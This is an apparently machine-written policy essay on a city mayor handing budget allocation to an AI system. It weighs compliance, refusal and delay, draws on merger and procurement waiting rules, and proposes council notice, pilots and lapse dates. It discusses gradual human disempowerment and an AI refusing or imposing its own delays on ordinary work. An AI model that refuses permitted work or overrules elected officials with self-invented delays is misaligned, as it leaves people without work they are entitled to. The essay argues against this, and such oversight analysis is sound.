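Suppose a city of 150,000 people spends $300 million a year. Each spring, eight analysts in the budget office check the departments' requests, the mayor proposes an allocation and the council votes on it. On 1 April the mayor tells the city's AI system to decide from now on how much each department gets, and to end the staff review. The next budget year starts on 1 July.

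### Comply, refuse or slow down

If the system complies, it has an allocation ready by the evening and the analysts move to other work. The council still votes in June, but nobody on the city's staff has checked the plan. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is control in practice and goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. The council would lose much of its influence over the allocation even though it still votes on it.

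Mistakes would also spread further. Lael Keiser, who teaches public affairs at the University of Missouri, says in KBIA's *An extra layer of protection* (2026) that one employee's mistakes usually stay isolated, while an AI model's can quickly affect many people. An analyst who misreads a library's heating bill leaves one building short of money, but a model may make the same mistake for every building the city owns.

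If the system refuses, the analysts keep their jobs only if the mayor gives up. Purchasing rules usually make it slow for a city to change suppliers, but somebody in the mayor's office can paste the departments' requests into a rival chatbot that afternoon. Refusing also rests on the assumption that the existing process is better. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that AI advice can improve low-quality decisions, and that the harm or benefit depends on what you compare it with. Here the comparison is with a budget office that adds 2% to last year's figures, which is a low standard.

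Under friction, the system agrees to the whole job and starts drafting an allocation the same day. The analysts keep checking the drafts, and only ending those checks has to wait. The city can therefore meet its July deadline whatever anyone decides, so the delay doesn't become a refusal.

### Five elements and what they cost

The council receives notice on 1 April. On 1 May the mayor has to say yes again, or nothing changes. From 1 July the system allocates the money for one department without staff review. This arrangement ends on 30 June of the following year unless the council renews or widens it.

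Assume that an analyst costs $90,000 a year, so the whole review costs $720,000.

| Element | How it protects the city | Cost | Who could evade it | Sign that it has become a formality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-day start date | Gives time to notice a problem and to respond | $60,000 in analysts' pay | A mayor who asks a month early, before he has a plan | Nobody meets, asks or edits anything during the 30 days |
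| Fresh yes | Keeps the review if the mayor does nothing, and shows him the terms again | An hour or two of his time | An assistant or another AI agent that sends the yes automatically | The yes arrives seconds after the message, in the words of the first request |
| Notice to the council | Tells people who can object | Some meeting time, and the mayor's control of the timing | A mayor who sends it during the summer recess or on page 400 of a meeting pack | No member ever opens it or asks a question |
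| Pilot on one department | Reveals mistakes while they are small | $630,000, for seven analysts who stay for the year | An official who picks the easiest department | Nobody wrote down in advance what result would stop the handover |
| Lapse date | Returns the job to staff if the council does nothing | $180,000 a year, for two analysts who can still do it | A council that renews for twenty years at once | Renewals pass without debate, and the two analysts haven't built a budget for years |

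The pilot costs ten times as much as the delay. Suppose a bad allocation would waste 1% of the budget, or $3 million. By the break-even rule, the 30-day start date pays for itself if it prevents such a mistake in 2% of cities. Adding the pilot raises the total cost to $690,000 over thirteen months, so the two together must prevent the mistake in 23% of cities. That is a large share, but the handover saves only $720,000 a year, or 0.24% of the budget, so the city loses money if the system's allocation is worse than the analysts' by a quarter of one percent.

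A thirty-day wait suits a council that meets monthly because it will nearly always include a meeting, while a two-week wait might fall between meetings.

The message that asks for approval again should name the departments, the total sum, the checks that will stop and the person responsible for errors. A person must write the reply, not the AI system. Cities already do something similar with money. *Bloomington City Council 10/7* (Red Tape Recordings, 2026) shows the council in Bloomington, Indiana, giving its budget ordinances second readings, with public comment on each.

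The city clerk should send the notice to the council, and the system should keep the review running until the clerk confirms that the notice was sent. Otherwise an AI system would write to politicians about the mayor on its own initiative, which no mayor would accept.

Notice matters most while a plan is still a proposal. In San Diego this year, four council members responded to the mayor's proposed budget with a plan to end a contract for licence-plate cameras and spend the roughly $2.2 million on libraries, recreation centres and the arts, according to KGTV's *San Diego councilmembers propose cutting police surveillance cameras*. They were at least one vote short of a majority. In Atlanta, dozens of residents asked the council not to cut the parks budget by nearly 5%, but it approved the cut by 13 votes to 2 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Police spending up, parks funding down in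 Atlanta’s largest budget ever* (2026)). One such defeat doesn't show that a hearing is a formality, because the majority may simply have disagreed. It would be a much worse sign if no proposal changed between the hearing and the vote for ten years.

A year-long pilot in which the system divides the street-repair money among streets would show the city whether the system is good at choosing streets. It wouldn't help the city decide whether to spend $16.5 million more on police while cutting parks, as Atlanta did, because that depends on what residents want. Even a perfect pilot therefore wouldn't justify handing over the split between departments. The system could instead draft three or four splits and leave the choice to the council.

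The lapse date is meant to keep the handover from becoming permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence and temporary delegation don't amount to disempowerment unless people have also permanently lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. A lapse date alone doesn't provide those means if everyone who knew how to build a budget has left, so the two remaining analysts should build one department's budget by hand each year.

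### A trial, and a rule for dropping the measure

No AI developer will get requests from hundreds of cities to hand over their budgets, so a trial has to include every organisation that asks an AI system to take over a whole class of decisions and end human review. A city would have to infer from the overall results what applies to its own case.

The developer would randomly assign organisations to three groups. The first would get immediate compliance with a warning. The second would get only the 30-day start date and the fresh confirmation, which are aimed at the person who made the request. The third would get all five elements, including notice to the organisation's board or council. The developer should assign whole organisations instead of single requests, because otherwise an official who met a delay could keep asking until a request went through immediately. With about 430 organisations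 in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of handovers that change.

The outcomes are handovers reconsidered, handovers reduced in scope, and users lost. As with the café owner, the developer has to follow up abandoned requests. It should also follow up lapsed handovers, since some organisations will have forgotten to renew. The pilot narrows every handover for a year, so a handover counts as reduced only if the organisation chooses a narrower scope afterwards.

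The developer should therefore measure at about eighteen months, and should write the rule for dropping a version before the trial starts. A reasonable rule is to drop a version if it changes fewer than three additional handovers per 100 compared with the warning alone, or if the extra users it loses outnumber the extra handovers it changes. The invented results below show how the rule would apply.

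| Out of 430 organisations in each group | Warning only | 30 days and a fresh yes | All five elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconsidered the handover | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Reduced its scope | 13 | 17 | 34 |
| Left for another service | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| Extra handovers changed | – | 8 | 34 |
| Extra users lost | – | 5 | 17 |

Three per 100 is about 13 organisations. The 30-day version changes only eight more handovers than the warning, so the developer drops it. The full version changes 34 more and loses 17 more users, so it stays. A difference of eight could easily be chance, so the shorter version may still be useful, but the developer would have no good reason to make people wait for it.

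Counting one lost user against one changed handover is strict. At 34 changes per 430 requests, a user would have to make about a dozen more such requests for her departure to mean one fewer changed handover. The strictness makes up for handovers that users made elsewhere without the developer knowing.

### Four claims about collective control

A developer could impose this friction simply to save cities from bad budgets. The broader argument is that it would help people keep control of their institutions and so slow the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That argument holds only if people make some handovers hastily, a delay changes some of those decisions, the changes add up, and users keep using the product despite the delay.

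The evidence of haste is mixed. In WSFL's *Local governments expand AI use while navigating transparency concerns*, Chris Jordan of the National League of Cities describes early enthusiasm, "particularly from elected officials", for integrating AI tools quickly. A survey by the software company Tyler Technologies, cited by KBIA, found that almost half of public-sector respondents were experimenting with AI, while only a third of leaders had a defined policy. But *Cities taking cautious stance on AI, panelists say* (Royal, 2026) reports that city officials on a July panel described a cautious approach. In September, Centralia, Missouri, passed an ordinance that requires staff to verify AI output and lets the city fire people who break the rules. None of these cities was handing its budget over to AI. Where officials do hurry, their enthusiasm seems to last for months, so a 30-day wait wouldn't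 outlast it, though a delay can still help if nobody has asked the obvious questions yet.

The claim that delay changes some handovers rests on evidence about individuals, where the effects are mostly a few percent. A city has the advantage that more people see the plan. Suppose each person who looks at it has a 2% chance of spotting something that changes it. A second look by the mayor then changes 2% of plans, while ten people looking independently change 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. The real figure would be lower, because council members of the same party don't judge independently and may not read the notice, but the calculation still supports giving notice more than it supports waiting.

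Whether the changes add up over time depends on whether a delay or a lapse date produces them. Suppose that each year 20% of the cities that still run their own budget reviews hand them over to AI. A delay that prevents one handover in twenty cuts this to 19%. With a lapse date, some cities that have handed over their reviews take them back each year, and may later hand them over again.

| | Cities without a review after ten years | Eventually |
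| --- | --- | --- |
| No friction | 89% | 100% |
| Delay that changes one handover in twenty | 88% | 100% |
| Lapse date, 2% of handovers taken back each year | 83% | 91% |
| Lapse date, 10% taken back each year | 65% | 67% |

In this model, the delay alone only postpones the same outcome by a few months, whereas even a low rate of cities taking the job back changes the outcome. The rates are invented, and the model treats cities as independent, although a city that sees its neighbours automate may feel safer doing the same.

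The claim that users stay despite friction is probably strongest for cities. In the earlier example, few users left over mild friction, and a city has to go through a purchasing process to switch. Its voters may also like the friction. In Keiser's surveys, people generally prefer AI systems in which humans dominate the decision or stay involved, and Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which a majority of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. But the mayor would decide whether to switch, and he may care more about saving $720,000.

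### Each step looked sensible

The city might never make one big request. In its first year it uses AI to sort complaints about potholes, and in the second to forecast tax income. Then the system drafts the parks budget, and later every budget, and the city doesn't replace two analysts who retire. During a pause before each step, the mayor considers whether that step is a good idea, and each time he can truthfully say yes. After six years nobody can check a budget, and no pause came at a moment when stopping would have seemed reasonable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that individual decisions could be reasonable while together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise them.

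This objection is serious because the five elements attach to a single request. The problem gets worse if the friction applies only to large handovers, since a city could make every handover small, intentionally or not. It also arises across cities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one expert imagines people delegating more and more decisions to the tools of the same two companies. Each city might have kept a good lapse date, yet none would see that the others depended on the same supplier.

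### A mayor who simply waits

Delay also has little effect on someone who has made up his mind. The mayor can wait until 1 May, say yes, choose a pilot that is bound to succeed, and persuade his council allies to renew it. He would then have met every condition, and the friction would have cost the city $60,000 in analysts' pay and $630,000 for the pilot.

This wouldn't be an objection to the café owner's delay, which was never meant to stop her once she had thought it over. But the mayor is using authority that belongs to other people. They may disagree however sure he is, so a delay should give them time to think as well.

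Governments already impose delays on people who are sure of what they want. Two of the best-established delays apply to company mergers and public contracts, and neither depends on people changing their minds.

### Mergers: thirty days for the government

Before 1976, rival American companies could merge quietly and wait for the government to find out. By then they had combined their businesses, and courts were often unwilling to separate them. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies report large deals in advance. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes the procedure:

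1. For most deals, the buyer and the seller each file a form with the FTC and the Justice Department.
2. They wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash offer to shareholders.
3. The agencies let the deal through, sometimes early, or ask for more documents.
4. If they ask, the companies can't close until they have substantially complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed.
5. The companies may then complete the deal unless the agency acts to stop it.

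In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies looked into 189 of them and asked for more documents in 41. They acted against 18 deals, two of which fell outside the reporting system. They went to court over five, and in the other 13 the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it. Nearly all the companies that reported deals therefore had to wait even though the agencies took no action against them. The agencies can shorten the wait. In 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests to end it early, but they granted only eight in the three previous years combined.

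The best evidence on the delay comes from deals that were exempt from it. In 2001, Congress raised the reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. So the reporting rule had been deterring companies from proposing some mergers, and those mergers don't appear in the agencies' own figures. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that this didn't prove harm to competition.

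*How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's later study of dialysis clinics, answers that objection for one industry. It covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, only around half of them reportable. Among reported deals that would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the companies sell clinics in up to 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt deals, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt deals that sharply increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates from a model that reporting every deal would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion for $10 million in extra agency costs, not counting what the companies would have spent on filing.

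The dialysis case resembles the city's series of sensible handovers. A single clinic might be worth $3 million to $5 million, too little for federal regulators to notice, but in a town with two clinics, selling one to the owner of the other ends all competition.

### Contracts: eight working days for the losing bidder

The UK government's *Contract Award Notices and Standstill* explains that when a British public body chooses a supplier, it must publish a notice and then wait at least eight working days before signing. If a supplier brings a legal challenge and notifies the public body within that time, signing is automatically suspended until the challenge ends or a court lifts the suspension. After that, a supplier who brings a challenge has to ask a court for an order. The rules exempt contracts in cases of extreme urgency and orders under existing framework agreements, so a public body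 that wants to avoid the wait can try to fit its contract into one of these exemptions.

A 2007 directive made a standstill before public contracts are signed compulsory across the EU. Before that, no emergency order from an ordinary court came fast enough to stop a contract from being signed, according to a European Commission report reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2017)28* (2017). Between 2009 and 2012, review bodies and courts across the EU made around 50,000 first-instance decisions on procurement disputes. A review typically cost 0.4–0.6% of the contract's value. In a public consultation, 82% of respondents said the rules gave public bodies more reason to follow procurement law, but only 170 people and organisations replied, some of them suppliers who benefit from being able to complain. Nobody seems to know how many contracts the standstill improved, and the Commission admitted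 that most countries collected so little structured information that performance was extremely difficult to assess.

In the United States, losing bidders for federal contracts can object by filing a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. They got some relief in 52% of protests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025), and the rate has stayed between 48% and 57% since 2021 (Mondaq's *Examining GAO's Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on Bid Protest Statistics*). The GAO upheld only 53 protests out of 1,737 closed cases. In nearly all the other successful protests, the contracting agency corrected its own decision after the protest. The 52% doesn't mean that half of all federal contracts had a flaw, because it covers only cases where a bidder thought a protest worth making. An objection needn't cause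 a long delay, since GAO (2025) reports that it decided every protest within 100 days.

### What the city could copy

In both systems the delay works because someone other than the chooser learns of the plan, has a reason to object and can stop it. The city so far has only the notice, so a mayor who is certain can wait out the 30 days. It needs a rule that if, say, three council members object within that time, the staff review continues until the full council has voted.

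The British guidance counts working days so that a public holiday doesn't shorten the standstill, and the city should likewise pause its clock when the council is in recess. If a British public body changes a directly awarded contract after giving notice, it has to publish the notice again and start a new wait. Similarly, if the mayor adds the police budget to his request in week three, the wait should start again.

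The merger rules also punish companies that act as if the wait were over. Three oil companies paid $5.6 million because one had let the others run much of its daily business before their deal closed. The city's equivalent would be a mayor moving the analysts to other offices on 2 April. That would end the review in practice, so the rule should require the analysts to stay in their posts until the wait is over.

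Finding people to object is harder. Merger agencies employ staff to read filings, and a losing bidder has a reason to object because it wants the contract. A council member has many other papers to read and may belong to the mayor's party. *The social consequences of AI delegation* says that a person in the loop needs time, information, incentives and enough engagement to contest the system's output, and the notice supplies only information. A department that expects to lose money is the city's nearest equivalent to a losing bidder. The clerk should send the notice to department heads and the analysts' union as well as the council.

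To catch a series of small handovers, the trigger has to depend on their total. The city would keep a public list of every decision it has given to an AI system, as Lebanon, New Hampshire, does with its AI tools. It would notify the council whenever a new handover took the share of the budget without staff review past 10%, 25% or 50%, or left fewer than two people able to do a job. Small yearly handovers would go ahead freely until one crossed a threshold. San Jose's annual review of how its algorithms affect residents could include a check of the list. One city's list would still not show whether many cities depended on the same few suppliers, which only a state or national body that collected the lists could see.

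### Who should set the friction

The AI system itself, its developer, the customer or the law could decide how much friction applies, and each has a different weakness.

Tomašev and colleagues make the case for the AI system itself adding friction. They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a worker carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems this covers anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, including work on a budget spreadsheet. They want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but ambiguous enough to question or pass to a person. The system is the only party that sees every request as it arrives, so it is well placed to ask the mayor whether he really means to end all review. But they also warn that agents tend to please whoever instructs them, and may not challenge a request when they should. A system that invented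 its own 30-day delay would also be overruling an elected government, on grounds that nobody could predict or appeal against. It should ask questions and flag totals, and let others decide how long any wait should be.

A developer can at least apply the same rule to everybody. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* moved developers from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for the loss of human autonomy, because their design determines how much autonomy people keep. This one person's judgement supports making developers build the tools, such as the confirmation message, the list and the lapse date, but it doesn't give a company a mandate to decide how a city governs itself. A developer that loses sales to a laxer rival also has a reason to weaken the rule.

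The customer knows the budget calendar and bears the costs, but "the customer" could mean the mayor or the council. If the mayor can switch the friction off, it constrains him only as long as he wants it to. A council can instead fix the notice, the objection rule and the lapse date by ordinance, and let the mayor choose the pilot department and the wording of the confirmation. Centralia's aldermen did something similar when they passed their AI rules as an ordinance and left supervisors to decide how far staff may use the tools.

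State law could bind every city and supplier, which would remove the reason to switch. It could also set the thresholds, though the merger rules show how badly a threshold can fail when legislators consider only large cases. Such a law would take years to pass, whereas a mayor can give the instruction immediately.

For a public body, the elected council should therefore decide how much friction to keep, within any limits set by state law. Until the council acts, the developer's default should be mild: keep the review running, ask the mayor to confirm, and have the clerk confirm that the council knows about the handover. The council, but not the mayor alone, could remove these steps.
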